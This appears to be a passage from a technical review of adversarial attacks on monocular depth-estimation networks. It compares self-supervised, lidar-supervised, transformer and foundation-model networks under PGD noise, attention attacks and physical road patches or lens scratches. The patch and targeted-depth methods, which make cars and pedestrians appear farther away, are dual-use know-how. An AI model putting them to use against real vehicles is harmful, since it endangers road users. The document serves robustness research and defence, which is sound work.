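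The network has to predict the white wall's depth from its surroundings and what it has learned from other images. If that evidence is weak, faint noise may be enough to change the prediction. Wong and colleagues found evidence for and against this. When they made Monodepth2 predict mirror images of street scenes, removing a white wall took surprisingly little noise. But when they tried to move one category of object at a time by 10%, the nature category, which presumably has plenty of texture, was among the easiest to move. They got within about 1% of the target for nature and vehicles, compared with about 6% for people and traffic signs. Size could explain the difference, since people and signs usually cover few pixels. These results all come from a self-supervised network, so they cannot show whether lidar training would have helped.

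The photometric loss may also tie depth too closely to colour edges. Depth affects this loss mainly where the colour changes, and Monodepth2's smoothness term penalises jumps in depth least at colour edges. An attacker might be able to change the predicted depth by adding or weakening faint edges. The noise that Wong and colleagues used to rescale scenes lay mostly along object boundaries and on the road, and they concluded that depth networks rely heavily on edges to judge scale. A lidar-trained network might also rely on edges, because real depth often changes at an object's outline, but Wong and colleagues did not map the noise for such a network on the same streets.

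Lidar also has weaknesses. Most pixels in KITTI's training images have no depth value, and the beams miss most of the upper part of the picture. A supervised network can output almost anything there without raising its loss, whereas the photometric loss covers the whole image. This might make the upper part of a supervised network's depth map easy to disturb. RMSE against lidar would not measure this damage, so the attacked depth map would have to be compared with the network's prediction for the clean image. *Monocular Depth Estimators* adds that depth sensors make errors and need accurate calibration and synchronisation with the camera, so the labels can be wrong as well as missing. None of the attacks described below tests whether missing or faulty labels make a network easier to fool.

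The two kinds of training may also differ little in fragility, because neither loss directly penalises a prediction for changing when the pixels change slightly. Both penalise wrong depths on the training images, so a network could have a very low loss of either kind and still predict very different depths after faint noise is added. Any difference in fragility would then be a side effect of training, which is hard to predict from the loss formula.

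### Early attacks on supervised networks

Hu and Okatani (2019), in *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a supervised network with a ResNet-50 encoder, trained on about 50,000 indoor images from NYUv2. On 654 test images, a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.05 (presumably on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) raised the RMSE from 0.555 to 1.055 metres. Ten steps raised it to 1.465 metres and cut the share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the measured depth from 84% to 25%. Each step was large enough to use the whole budget, so smaller steps might have done more damage.

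Hu and Okatani used NYUv2 labels with the gaps filled in, so their network had a label at every pixel, but it was still easy to fool. Supervised networks can therefore be fragile even with dense labels, though sparse labels may make them more fragile outdoors.

They also looked at which pixels the attack depended on. A second network selected a small set of pixels from which the depth network could still estimate depth fairly well. Blanking out the rest raised the error on clean images to 0.683 metres. When the pixels were selected using the clean image, the one-step attack raised the error only to 0.696 metres, so most of the damage had come through pixels that the depth network could largely do without. A real system has no clean image from which to select the pixels, so this was not yet a defence, and attacking both networks together brought the error back up to 1.052 metres. The experiment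 suggests that a supervised network can be sensitive to parts of the image that carry little depth information, a weakness one might have blamed on the photometric loss.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger errors outdoors, where larger errors are possible. They trained four networks on KITTI's lidar labels, with the same type of decoder but different convolutional encoders. Before the attack, the RMSE was between 4.2 and 4.7 metres. With a budget of 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255 (about 0.063 on a scale of 0 to 1), 20 steps of iterative FGSM raised it to between 25 and 42 metres, while a single step raised it only to about 12 metres.

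Their targeted attack was just as effective. It raised the mean predicted depth of nearby cars, pedestrians and riders from about 21 metres to between 56 and 79 metres, depending on the network. In one image, they could change a car's predicted depth from 11.4 metres to anywhere between 4.4 and 80.8 metres, with little change to the rest of the scene. Training on measured distances evidently does not stop an attacker from choosing the distance a network predicts for a car.

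### How much self-supervised networks differ among themselves

*Monocular Depth Estimators* attacked six networks, all of them self-supervised. Five had learned from video, while the original Monodepth had learned from stereo pairs. The attack works on the features inside the network instead of the final depth map. At each layer $l$ that it uses, it multiplies the features of the clean image by those of the attacked image to get $F_l$, and then minimises

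$$L_{\mathrm{dfa}} = \sum_l W_l \log\bigl[1 + E(F_l^2) - E(F_l)^2\bigr]$$

Here $W_l$ is a weight for the layer and $E$ is the average, so the part of the bracket after the 1 is the variance of $F_l$. Minimising the variance weakens strong features and strengthens weak ones until the decoder has little useful information left. The noise was universal (one pattern for all images).

The table gives the RMSE on KITTI in metres. The patch measures 100 by 100 pixels, about 2% of the image, and the noise has a strength of 0.1.

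| Network | Training images | Clean | With patch | With universal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | video | 6.17 | 9.27 | 10.17 |
| DDVO | video | 5.51 | 7.60 | 18.39 |
| B2F | video | 5.16 | 6.60 | 10.22 |
| SCSFM | video | 5.23 | 8.03 | 9.83 |
| Monodepth | stereo pairs | 5.20 | 7.12 | 12.07 |
| Monodepth2 | video | 4.91 | 6.17 | 13.55 |

Under universal noise, the error of the worst network was almost twice that of the best, although all six learned by reconstructing one view from another. The ranking also depends on the attack. SCSFM had the largest relative increase in error under the patch, 54%, but the lowest error under noise. Monodepth2 had the lowest error under the patch and the second highest under noise. Because networks trained the same way vary this much, we can learn very little about the effect of the training signal by comparing one self-supervised network with one supervised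 network. The test in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* has this limitation. A patch worked well on a network by Guo and colleagues but had a limited effect on one by Lee and colleagues, and the suggested reason was that the second network is more complex.

Universal noise allows a rough comparison across studies, because Zhang and colleagues tried it on three of their lidar-trained networks. Their strongest version, which simultaneously attacked a network that labels each pixel as road, car and so on, raised the depth networks' RMSE to between 8.6 and 9.8 metres with a budget of 0.063. The six self-supervised networks had errors from about 6.5 to 11 metres at a strength of 0.05, which is a similar budget if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1. The ranges overlap, so there is no sign of a large difference between the two kinds of network. However, the studies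 used different attacks and test images, and the self-supervised networks were less accurate to begin with, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction.

### Rescaling and flipping scenes

Wong and colleagues attacked self-supervised and supervised networks with the same method, but mainly on different kinds of scene, so their study is not a direct comparison. The attack pushed each network's prediction towards a chosen depth map, with perturbation budgets from 0.002 to 0.02 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The outdoor tests used 200 KITTI images and mainly targeted the stereo-trained Monodepth2, while the indoor tests targeted the supervised network VNL on NYUv2.

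Attacks easily made Monodepth2 predict that a scene was nearer or farther away than it was. With the smallest noise budget, the predicted depths came within about 1% of targets 5% nearer or farther, and with the largest, they came within about 0.5% of targets 10% nearer or farther. Moving a scene nearer took almost exactly as much noise as moving it farther away. The remaining errors were mostly at depths of around 10 metres.

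Changing the layout of the predicted scene was harder. Mirroring it from left to right took about twice as much total noise as making it 10% farther away. Turning it upside down never fully worked, and the prediction was still about 15% from the target at the largest noise limit. In failed attempts, parts of the cars and the road stayed at the bottom of the depth map.

For VNL the order was reversed, and an upside-down scene was easier to produce than a left-right mirror image. The training data is a better explanation for Monodepth2's resistance to vertical flips than self-supervised training is. KITTI's street scenes nearly always have the nearby road at the bottom, while indoor images are less regular. Monodepth2 can reduce its photometric loss by learning the street layout, and a supervised network could reduce its loss in the same way, because the lidar measurements follow the same pattern.

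Monodepth2's mistakes on upside-down street images support this explanation. They do not rule out an effect of the training signal, because the two networks also differ in design and in the range of distances they predict. To separate the causes, one could attack a lidar-trained network on KITTI, or train Monodepth2 on indoor video and try the flip again. Wong and colleagues did neither, and the other two networks they attacked, Monodepth and PackNet, were also self-supervised and worked on outdoor scenes.

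The failed flips are also weak evidence that Monodepth2 is secure. It resisted them because it relies on a pixel's height in the image, whatever the image contains. That reliance also causes errors on upside-down photographs, and it did not stop the attacker from changing the predicted distance of the whole scene by 10%.

### Changing the signal while keeping the network

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Against Physical-World Attacks*. They compared their method of hardening self-supervised networks, which needs no depth labels, with alternatives that use labels. They started every version from the same published Monodepth2, which had learned from both video and stereo pairs on KITTI, and trained each for three more epochs (passes through the training data).

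For each training example, the researchers pasted a picture of a car into two neighbouring views of a street, at a distance of 5 to 10 metres and an angle of up to 30 degrees. They then altered up to a tenth of the car's pixels, with no limit on how much each pixel could change, to make the car appear farther away. They gave the network the altered image and corrected its prediction in one of three ways.

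The view-synthesis version trained the network to predict depth from the altered image that could reconstruct the clean target view from the other view, using the usual photometric loss. The pseudo-label version trained the network to match the depth that the original Monodepth2 predicted for the clean image, using a squared-error loss. The third version replaced the pseudo-labels with ground-truth depth.

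Cheng and colleagues tested the results on 100 street backgrounds, with the car 5 to 30 metres away. The table shows how many metres each network's predicted depth changed under attack, on average, compared with its prediction for the clean scene. PGD budgets are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Attack on the car | Before hardening | View synthesis | Pseudo-labels | Ground-truth depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
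| A tenth of the pixels, by any amount | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| A fifth of the pixels, by any amount | 8.83 | 0.34 | 1.59 | 0.98 |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 2.44 |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 6.14 | 5.11 |

All three methods helped a great deal, and view synthesis helped most. It left the network only slightly less accurate on ordinary KITTI images. Mean absolute error was 2.13 metres before hardening and 2.16 metres after hardening with either view synthesis or pseudo-labels. RMSE rose from 4.63 metres to 4.82 with view synthesis and to 4.65 with pseudo-labels. The longer paper Cheng and colleagues published in 2024 reports the same comparison with the same numbers, so it is not an independent replication.

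These results compare training signals for hardening a network. They don't tell us whether ordinary networks are easier to attack when they learn from video instead of lidar, because even the version in the last column first learned depth from video and stereo pairs, and then trained with ground-truth depth for only three epochs. The unhardened column also contains only one network, so we can't tell whether a supervised Monodepth2 would have started above or below 11.68 metres.

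The last two columns come closest to isolating the effect of measured depth, since only the labels differ between them. The ground-truth version did better in all four tests, by only 0.09 metres under PGD at 0.1 and by about a metre at 0.2. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the lack of real labels was not what limited the pseudo-label method.

It is harder to explain why hardening with view synthesis worked best. The researchers attribute this to view synthesis following the network's original training procedure, which its designers had carefully developed and tested. If that is right, the advantage may come from keeping the loss the network was first trained with, and a network first trained on lidar labels might respond best to hardening with lidar labels. The researchers did not test this.

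The form of the loss could also matter, because it changed along with the training signal. The formula for stereo pairs shows that the photometric loss is much more sensitive to a one-metre error on a nearby car than on a distant building, whereas a squared error in metres weights the two equally. If Cheng and colleagues computed the squared error in metres, view synthesis weighted nearby objects far more heavily than training on labels did. The test measured the depth of a fairly near object. A label-based loss on inverse depth might close some of the gap.

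The advantage of view synthesis over pseudo-labels also depends on the attack used during hardening. When Monodepth2 was hardened with PGD, its error under PGD at 0.1 was 1.38 metres with view synthesis and 1.64 metres with pseudo-labels, a much smaller gap than when it was hardened with an attack that alters a limited number of pixels. Across both hardening methods, two networks and eight test attacks, view synthesis had the lower error in 29 of 32 comparisons. The largest exception was Depth Hints hardened with PGD and attacked with a budget of 0.2, where the error was 6.14 metres with view synthesis and 4.22 metres with pseudo-labels.

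A weak attack does not seem to explain the result. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, should normally do at least as much damage as plain PGD. It did less damage to the view-synthesis version, 0.93 metres compared with 1.53 at a budget of 0.1, which suggests that at least one of the searches was incomplete. It did more damage to the pseudo-label version, 3.28 metres compared with 2.53. Under the more damaging attack for each version, view synthesis was still damaged less, by 1.53 metres compared with 3.28.

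View synthesis kept a smaller lead over pseudo-labels on some objects that were absent from the hardening images. When an attack changed a tenth of the pixels of a grey Volvo, the error was 1.57 metres with view synthesis and 1.86 with pseudo-labels, compared with 6.38 before hardening. View synthesis also did better on indoor images from NYUv2, where PGD at 0.1 caused an error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.96 for pseudo-labels. The advantage therefore extends beyond one car and beyond street scenes, at least for a network that began as self-supervised.

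Cheng and colleagues also trained Monodepth2 from scratch on attacked images, using view synthesis. This network was more robust than the fine-tuned one, especially against strong attacks, but its mean error on clean images was higher, at 2.47 metres compared with 2.16. They did not repeat the from-scratch training with lidar labels, so they had no comparison of the two training methods without the shared starting point.

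## Are transformer depth networks harder to attack than convolutional ones?

The six self-supervised networks in *Monocular Depth Estimators* differed widely in fragility although they all learned by view reconstruction, so something besides the training signal must matter, possibly the encoder. Chawla and colleagues trained depth networks with convolutional and transformer encoders on the same videos with the same losses, and the transformers did better under attack. However, their main attack was weak, and one of the two transformers had only a small advantage on KITTI. In image classification, where the question has been studied more closely, a similar advantage disappeared once researchers trained the convolutional network with parts of the transformer's recipe.

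### How noise passes through convolution and attention

A convolution combines only neighbouring positions, so changing one pixel affects only nearby features at first. The affected area grows as the image passes through more layers and shrinks. ResNet-101, a convolutional encoder with 101 layers, reduces a 640 by 192 pixel image to a 20 by 6 grid. Each position on that grid depends on a large part of the image, though mostly on the pixels near the centre of that part.

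DeiT-base, a vision transformer, cuts the same image into 480 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and keeps all 480 tokens through 12 layers. In each layer, self-attention computes a weighted average over all the tokens:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} W x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is token $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1 for each $i$. The weights also depend on the image, because the network computes them by comparing tokens with each other. If an attack changes each token by a small amount $\delta_j$, the result changes by roughly

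$$\Delta z_i \approx \sum_j a_{ij} W \delta_j + \sum_j \Delta a_{ij}\, W x_j$$

The first sum is an average of the changes, and averaging can dilute an attack. With equal weights, a change to one token shrinks to 1/480 of its size. Independent random changes to all 480 tokens mostly cancel, leaving about 1/√480, or 1/22, of their typical size. But PGD noise isn't random, and if the attacker shifts every token in the same direction, the average shifts by the full amount. A transformer also adds each layer's input back to its output, so averaging never completely removes the change to a token.

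The second sum comes from changes in the weights, and it can make an attack worse. Suppose all 480 tokens start with equal weight, and a patch raises the score of one token by $s$ before the softmax function converts scores into weights. That token's weight becomes $e^s/(e^s+479)$, so an increase of about 6.2 in its score raises its weight from 0.2% to 50%.

Transformers might therefore resist an attack better when their attention is widely spread. *PatchGuard* (2025) argues for this mathematically and compares concentrated attention to the small neighbourhoods of a convolutional network. It also sorts medical images into five groups by how widely a transformer spreads its attention over them, and the transformer was less vulnerable on images with wider attention. But the groups contain different images, so some other difference between the images could explain the result.

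Some researchers think transformer classifiers are also more robust because they depend less on high-frequency information, which is the rapid variation from pixel to pixel. Others measured no advantage. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reviews both positions.

### The same training signal with different encoders

Chawla and colleagues used Monodepth2's losses for all their networks. Their convolutional network was Monodepth2 with ResNet-101 in place of the small ResNet-18. Their transformer networks combined a DeiT-base or PVT-b4 encoder with their modified DPT decoder. PVT, the pyramid vision transformer, starts from overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, spaced 4 pixels apart, and reduces the resolution in stages.

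The pose network, which estimates the camera's motion during training, also needs an encoder, so the researchers tried all four combinations of ResNet-101 and DeiT-base in the depth and pose networks. They trained each combination three times on 39,810 KITTI images and reported the average RMSE on 697 test images. The attack was PGD with budgets from 0.25 to 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. All budgets below use this scale unless stated otherwise. The table gives the RMSE in metres.

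| Depth encoder | Pose encoder | Clean | Budget 1 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 | Rise at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 | 4.855 | 5.736 | 6.742 | 7.192 | 7.882 | 62% |
| ResNet-101 | DeiT-base | 4.810 | 5.596 | 6.472 | 6.892 | 7.786 | 62% |
| DeiT-base | ResNet-101 | 4.765 | 5.574 | 6.742 | 7.299 | 7.850 | 65% |
| DeiT-base | DeiT-base | 4.783 | 5.475 | 6.486 | 6.971 | 7.464 | 56% |
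| PVT-b4 | PVT-b4 | 4.542 | 4.790 | 5.196 | 5.441 | 5.752 | 27% |

The network with PVT in both places was by far the hardest to attack. Its error at a budget of 16 was about the same as the all-convolutional network's at a budget of 1. DeiT did much worse than PVT. At the largest budget, the gap between their errors was 1.7 metres, four times the gap between DeiT and ResNet-101. The choice of transformer therefore mattered more than the choice between a transformer and a convolutional network.

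Chawla and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to their global view of the image, which should help them correct local disturbances using the rest of the scene. This explanation would suit a patch attack better, because PGD noise covers the whole image and leaves no clean part to rely on. It also doesn't explain why PVT did so much better than DeiT, which attends to the whole image at constant resolution. They suggest that PVT's overlapping patches and pyramid of resolutions explain that difference. Convolutional networks have both features too, so if they are right, much of PVT's robustness may come from what the two architectures share.

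In the middle rows of the table, replacing only the depth encoder with DeiT made no difference at a budget of 4 and slightly increased the error at 8, while replacing only the pose encoder reduced the error at every budget. This is surprising because only the depth network runs after training, so one would expect its encoder to matter most. Of the four combinations of ResNet-101 and DeiT, the one with the lowest error at budgets of 4 and 8 had a convolutional depth network.

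The transformer's advantage was clearer on DDAD, a driving dataset from American and Japanese cities with depths up to 250 metres. At a budget of 16, the error rose from 13.295 to 22.379 metres with ResNet-101 in both networks (68%), and from 13.195 to 18.379 metres with DeiT in both (39%). The error with DeiT at a budget of 16 was lower than the error with ResNet-101 at a budget of 8 (19.236 metres). This was the best result for DeiT in the study, but the test used only 11 of the dataset's 50 test sequences.

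Chawla and colleagues also tried to make the networks predict mirrored or upside-down scenes, as Wong and colleagues had done. They used budgets of 1, 2 and 4 and averaged the RMSE over all three. The error was about 7% lower with DeiT in both networks than with ResNet-101 in both, at 7.386 versus 7.909 metres for left-right flips and 6.795 versus 7.354 metres for upside-down flips.

That gap is modest, and a change unrelated to the depth encoder moved the results by up to half as much. When the researchers repeated the training with a pose network that also estimated the camera's focal length and image centre, the convolutional network's error under left-right flips fell from 7.909 to 7.641 metres, while DeiT's rose from 7.386 to 7.491. That left DeiT only 2% better. The tables don't include the spread across the three training runs, so it is hard to say how much of this is chance.

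### An attack on the training loss

The untargeted attack followed the photometric loss that trained the networks, and not the error in depth. The image enters this loss in several ways. Writing $x$ for the attacked image, $D$ for the predicted depth and $T$ for the predicted camera motion, the gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\frac{dD}{dx} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial T}\frac{dT}{dx}$$

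This assumes that the attacked image replaces the clean one everywhere in the loss. The first term is the direct effect of changing the image that the reconstruction must match, which can make the match worse without changing the predicted depth. The last term is the effect of misleading the pose network. Only the middle term concerns depth, and it is close to zero on blank or distant surfaces, where the photometric loss hardly depends on depth. PGD uses only the sign of the total at each pixel, so the other two terms can determine whether a pixel's value goes up or down.

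The flip results suggest that the untargeted attack was indeed weak. An attack that is free to cause any error should do at least as much damage as one that must produce a mirror image. But averaged over the same budgets of 1, 2 and 4, the untargeted attack raised the convolutional network's error to only 6.25 metres, compared with 7.91 for left-right flips. The flip attack computes its gradient directly from the predicted depth. Zhang and colleagues also attacked depth directly, with the same budget of 16 and the same 20 steps, and raised the error of lidar-trained convolutional networks on KITTI to between 25 and 42 metres. Their networks had learned from a different signal, but the attack probably explains much of such a large gap.

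A weak attack could change the ranking if the photometric loss is a worse guide to depth errors for one architecture than for the other. The most obvious possible cause is the pose network. If a transformer pose network is easier to disrupt, the attack may raise the loss mainly by changing the estimated motion, which would leave the depth map unharmed and make the depth network look robust. This could explain why changing only the pose encoder helped. Alternatively, a transformer pose network may estimate motion more accurately during training and so produce a better depth network. An attack on predicted depth alone would separate these explanations, because it would not involve the pose network.

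The flip attacks come close to such a test because their gradient bypasses the photometric loss. Models with DeiT in both networks still did better against them than models with ResNet-101 in both, so the ranking doesn't depend entirely on the flawed attack, at least for small perturbation budgets.

The number of steps is another weakness. For a budget $\epsilon$, Chawla and colleagues used the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$ steps, rounding the second number up, and each step changed a pixel by 1. This gives 20 steps at a budget of 16, 5 steps at a budget of 4 and a single step at budgets below 1. Even with 20 steps, a pixel that moves in the wrong direction more than twice can no longer change by the full 16. If gradients change direction more often in a transformer, the attack will use less of its budget there, and the transformer will seem more robust than it is. Silva and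 colleagues attribute the supposed robustness of transformers partly to outputs that depend on the input in a severely nonlinear way, but this could just as well mean that attackers need more steps.

However, more attack steps do not necessarily favor the convolutional network. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) attacked an adversarially trained transformer classifier and an adversarially trained CNN classifier. The transformer was ahead by about 5 percentage points after 5 steps of PGD and by 8 after 100 steps. Depth networks without adversarial training might behave differently, which would be easy to check by running the attack for longer.

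The error measure could also hide a difference between the two architectures. Chawla and colleagues rescaled each predicted depth map before comparing it with the measured depth, which removes any uniform change in scale caused by the attack. If an attack could make whole scenes appear farther away more easily for a transformer than for a convolutional network, these results wouldn't show it.

Transformers can fail badly when an attack targets the predicted depth directly. Silva and colleagues tested depth networks with DINOv2 encoders on indoor images from NYUv2. Their PGD attack, with a budget of 8, made the RMSE five to six times as large, raising it from 0.49 to 2.60 metres for the small encoder, ViT-S, and from 0.46 to 2.74 metres for the larger ViT-B. In the study by Chawla and colleagues, the same budget raised the error of the network with DeiT in both places by only 46%.

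The DINOv2 networks also did worse than the convolutional network that Hu and Okatani attacked on the same dataset. That network's error less than tripled, even under a larger budget of about 13. The comparison doesn't support the idea that a transformer encoder protects a depth network, but it doesn't establish that transformers are more fragile either, because the coarse steps in Hu and Okatani's attack may have made it weaker. Further tests could use the attack in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, which increases the absolute difference between predicted and measured depth and works for either architecture.

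### Size, pretraining and the dispute over classifiers

The encoders that Chawla and colleagues compared also differ in size. ResNet-101 has about 45 million parameters, DeiT-base about 86 million and PVT-b4 about 63 million. The gap on KITTI was small, and a convolutional encoder as large as DeiT might close it. Size can't be the whole explanation, because PVT is smaller than DeiT and was much harder to attack.

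Differences in training are harder to rule out. All the encoders started from ImageNet weights, but Chawla and colleagues did not test how the pretraining recipe affects robustness. They also trained the transformers with a different version of the optimiser and a learning rate ten times lower. This probably kept the transformers closer to their pretrained weights, making them more likely to retain anything useful from pretraining. The decoders differed as well, so the study compares complete networks more than encoders.

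Classification research shows how much such differences can matter. Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared large transformers with small convolutional networks and trained them differently. They compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, and trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet. Both classified about 77% of clean images correctly.

They first attacked the two networks with AutoAttack, a group of attacks that includes Square Attack and two versions of PGD. With a tiny budget of about 0.25, DeiT-S classified 22.1% of images correctly and ResNet-50 17.8%. With a budget of 4, both were wrong on every image. The transformer therefore had an advantage only at the smaller budget.

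Adversarial training produced a larger gap at first. Under 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4, DeiT-S classified 40.3% of images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 32.3%. Bai and colleagues then replaced ReLU, ResNet-50's usual activation function (the formula each layer applies to its outputs), with GELU, the smooth alternative that transformers use. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. With GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 40.3%. When DeiT-S was trained with the optimiser and milder image distortions that are usual for ResNet, its score fell to 31.9%, so either change was enough to account for the whole gap.

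Their result for patches may matter more for ordinary depth networks, because it involves no adversarial training. The attacker could place up to four textured patches on an image, covering at most a tenth of it. DeiT-S was right on 47.7% of these images and ResNet-50 on 19.7%. This gap is weak evidence for attention, because DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, and ResNet-50 had not. With CutMix, ResNet-50 reached 49.1%, and with random colour and shape distortions added it reached 52.4%. It also kept its lead over DeiT-S when the attacker used ten patches.

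Chawla and colleagues started from DeiT weights. If these came from the usual recipe, they were pretrained with CutMix, which standard ResNet weights were not. That could explain part of the DeiT encoder's advantage on KITTI and DDAD. But training for depth might erase the effect of CutMix, since the networks then see tens of thousands of driving images without pasted patches. Testing this would require pretraining both encoders with the same recipe, attaching the same decoder, and attacking the predicted depth.

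Later work on classifiers has not found a general advantage for transformers either. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, gave 36 convolutional and transformer classifiers the same adversarial training, and attacked some of them with noise computed on others, using a budget of 16. When both networks were convolutional, the target classified only 9.0% of images correctly, compared with 12.0% when both were transformers. Bai and colleagues did find that transformers were more accurate on unfamiliar images, an advantage that seemed to come from attention itself, but this is also disputed. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) argues that convolutional networks with a few design elements borrowed from transformers can do better even on these images, and Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, found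 no clear winner.

### Attacking attention directly

Attention also gives attackers a target that convolutional networks don't have. Silva and colleagues looked for noise that changes where a transformer attends, without using the depth prediction or any labels. They compared the attention weights in the last layer for the clean image, $A$, with those for the attacked image, $A'$, and minimised

$$L_{\mathrm{atn}} = \sum_h \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r,c} A_{h,r,c}\, A'_{h,r,c}$$

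where $n$ is the number of image patches and $h$ runs over the attention heads, which are the separate sets of weights within a layer. The loss is large when the two sets of weights agree. Reducing it takes weight away from the patches that mattered most in the clean image. Since the weights for each token must add up to 1, the lost weight goes to other patches.

With a budget of 8, this attack raised the depth error on NYUv2 from 0.49 to 1.50 metres for ViT-S and from 0.46 to 1.35 metres for ViT-B. Attacking the encoder's output features instead of its attention raised it somewhat less, to 1.44 and 1.07 metres. Combining the two attacks was no more effective. Silva and colleagues think attention matters more for depth than for classification because depth depends on how different parts of the image relate to each other.

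An attacker who knows only the shared encoder can compute the noise without knowing what a system uses the encoder for, so the noise can harm several systems at once. But the attack on predicted depth did far more damage, with errors of 2.60 and 2.74 metres. Attention is therefore a weak point that attackers can use, but not necessarily the weakest. The study includes no convolutional depth network, and an attack on the internal features of one could be equally effective. *Monocular Depth Estimators* had already used such an attack successfully on self-supervised networks.

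It is less clear whether patches can exploit attention in depth networks. The softmax calculation shows that a small region could in principle dominate the average, and Liu and colleagues' road patches fooled both convolutional and transformer networks, but neither result shows that the patches worked by capturing attention. Testing that would require recording the attention weights with and without the patch. For classifiers, *Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a patch attack first used on convolutional networks against several transformers, with success rates from 40% to over 99%. The rates varied with the method and amount of pretraining, so even among transformers, the architecture alone is a poor guide to how well a patch will work.

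Recent physical attacks on depth networks have not shown whether transformers are harder to attack than convolutional networks. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, designed scratches for a camera's lens cover that turn headlights or reflections into streaks. In simulated tests at night, the scratches made md4all, a depth network built for difficult conditions, place cars up to 32% nearer, and made another network, DCPI-Depth, place them up to 36% farther away. Monodepth2's estimates were much easier to push nearer than farther. The three networks responded differently to the same kind of streak, but He and colleagues did not vary the encoder while keeping the rest of a network fixed, so the differences can't be attributed to architecture.

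## What happens when one attack is run on all three kinds?

Liu and colleagues attacked self-supervised networks, supervised networks and foundation models with the same kind of road patch, using the same streets and obstacles. The foundation models MiDaS and Depth Anything were among the three hardest networks to fool. All three self-supervised networks were easier to fool, but a network the paper calls DPT was the easiest. Foundation models rank as either the most or the least robust kind, depending on whether DPT counts as one of them. Under other physical attacks, the self-supervised networks mostly rank in the same order, but those tests include too few networks of the other kinds to show how the three kinds compare.

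### A patch on the road

The patch looks like a road marking and makes whatever stands beyond it appear farther away, so an approaching car brakes too late. Earlier attacks put a patch on the obstacle itself, so every obstacle needed its own, and the threat ended when the obstacle moved away.

Liu and colleagues chose the road because of their saliency analysis, the measurement of each pixel's influence described earlier. They took the mean predicted depth in a region $M$ and computed its gradient with respect to every pixel:

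$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\in\{R,G,B\}}\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{mean}(f_M(x))}{\partial x_c}\right|$$

Here $f_M(x)$ is the predicted depth inside the region and $x_c$ is one colour channel of the image. Where $S$ is large, a small change to the pixel noticeably changes the region's predicted depth. Influential pixels appeared on the road even when the region was elsewhere.

Gradients can't reliably predict the effect of a change as large as a patch. A more direct test on Monodepth2 compared patches of similar size in three places: on the road, above the obstacle, and to its right, like a roadside billboard. The road patch produced mean relative shifts of 1.87 to 3.16, depending on the type of obstacle, where a shift of 1 means the predicted depth doubles. The other two positions produced shifts of only 0.21 to 0.51. This is good evidence that Monodepth2 relies on the road, but the paper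 doesn't repeat the test on the other seven networks.

The saliency maps also don't measure how strongly each network depends on the road. The published examples show the same pattern in Monodepth2, GLPN and DPT, yet DPT's shift under attack was 11 times GLPN's. Reliance on the road may explain why the attack works, but it doesn't explain why some networks are much more vulnerable than others.

To make the patches, the researchers used 100 street scenes from KITTI and 150 pictures of cars, pedestrians and roadblocks, keeping 60 of the pictures for testing. Four points along the edges of the lane gave the perspective. A program laid the patch on the lane and pasted an obstacle at its far end, about 12 metres from the camera. The researchers then optimised the patch to raise the predicted depth of the whole obstacle, giving double weight to the pixels whose predicted depth had changed least.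 Other loss terms kept the patch looking like a road marking and the predicted depth of the road beneath it steady.

Each patch was made for one network and had almost no effect on others, so "the same attack" here means the same procedure run eight times. The researchers also printed a patch for Monodepth2 and placed it on a model road at about 1:50 scale, where it produced an average shift of 1.09. They did not test the other networks this way.

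### Results for eight networks

The table gives the mean relative shift for each type of obstacle. The last column shows the share of the obstacle's pixels whose predicted depth rose by more than 14%.

| Network | Kind | Pedestrians | Cars | Roadblocks | Average shift | Affected-region ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | self-supervised | 2.431 | 1.868 | 3.157 | 2.485 | 0.976 |
| Depth Hints | self-supervised | 1.319 | 0.941 | 1.108 | 1.123 | 0.944 |
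| ManyDepth | self-supervised | 0.977 | 0.583 | 1.211 | 0.924 | 0.942 |
| AdaBins | supervised | 2.151 | 1.008 | 2.334 | 1.831 | 0.999 |
| GLPN | supervised | 0.649 | 0.245 | 0.300 | 0.398 | 0.839 |
| MiDaS | foundation model | 0.329 | 0.240 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.833 |
| Depth Anything | foundation model | 0.518 | 0.469 | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.973 |
| DPT | unclear | 5.589 | 3.562 | 4.314 | 4.488 | 0.999 |

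The attack moved most of the obstacle for every network, with affected-region ratios from 0.83 to 1.00. These ratios hardly distinguish the networks, though, because the 14% threshold is low. Depth Anything and Monodepth2 have almost the same ratio, but Monodepth2's average shift is five times as large.

The relative shifts separate the networks much more clearly. They average 1.511 for the three self-supervised networks and 0.405 for the two foundation models, MiDaS and Depth Anything. Both foundation models shifted less than every self-supervised network for every type of obstacle. The groups are very small, so this apparent advantage could be due to chance. If the order of the five networks were random, MiDaS and Depth Anything would take the two lowest places one time in ten.

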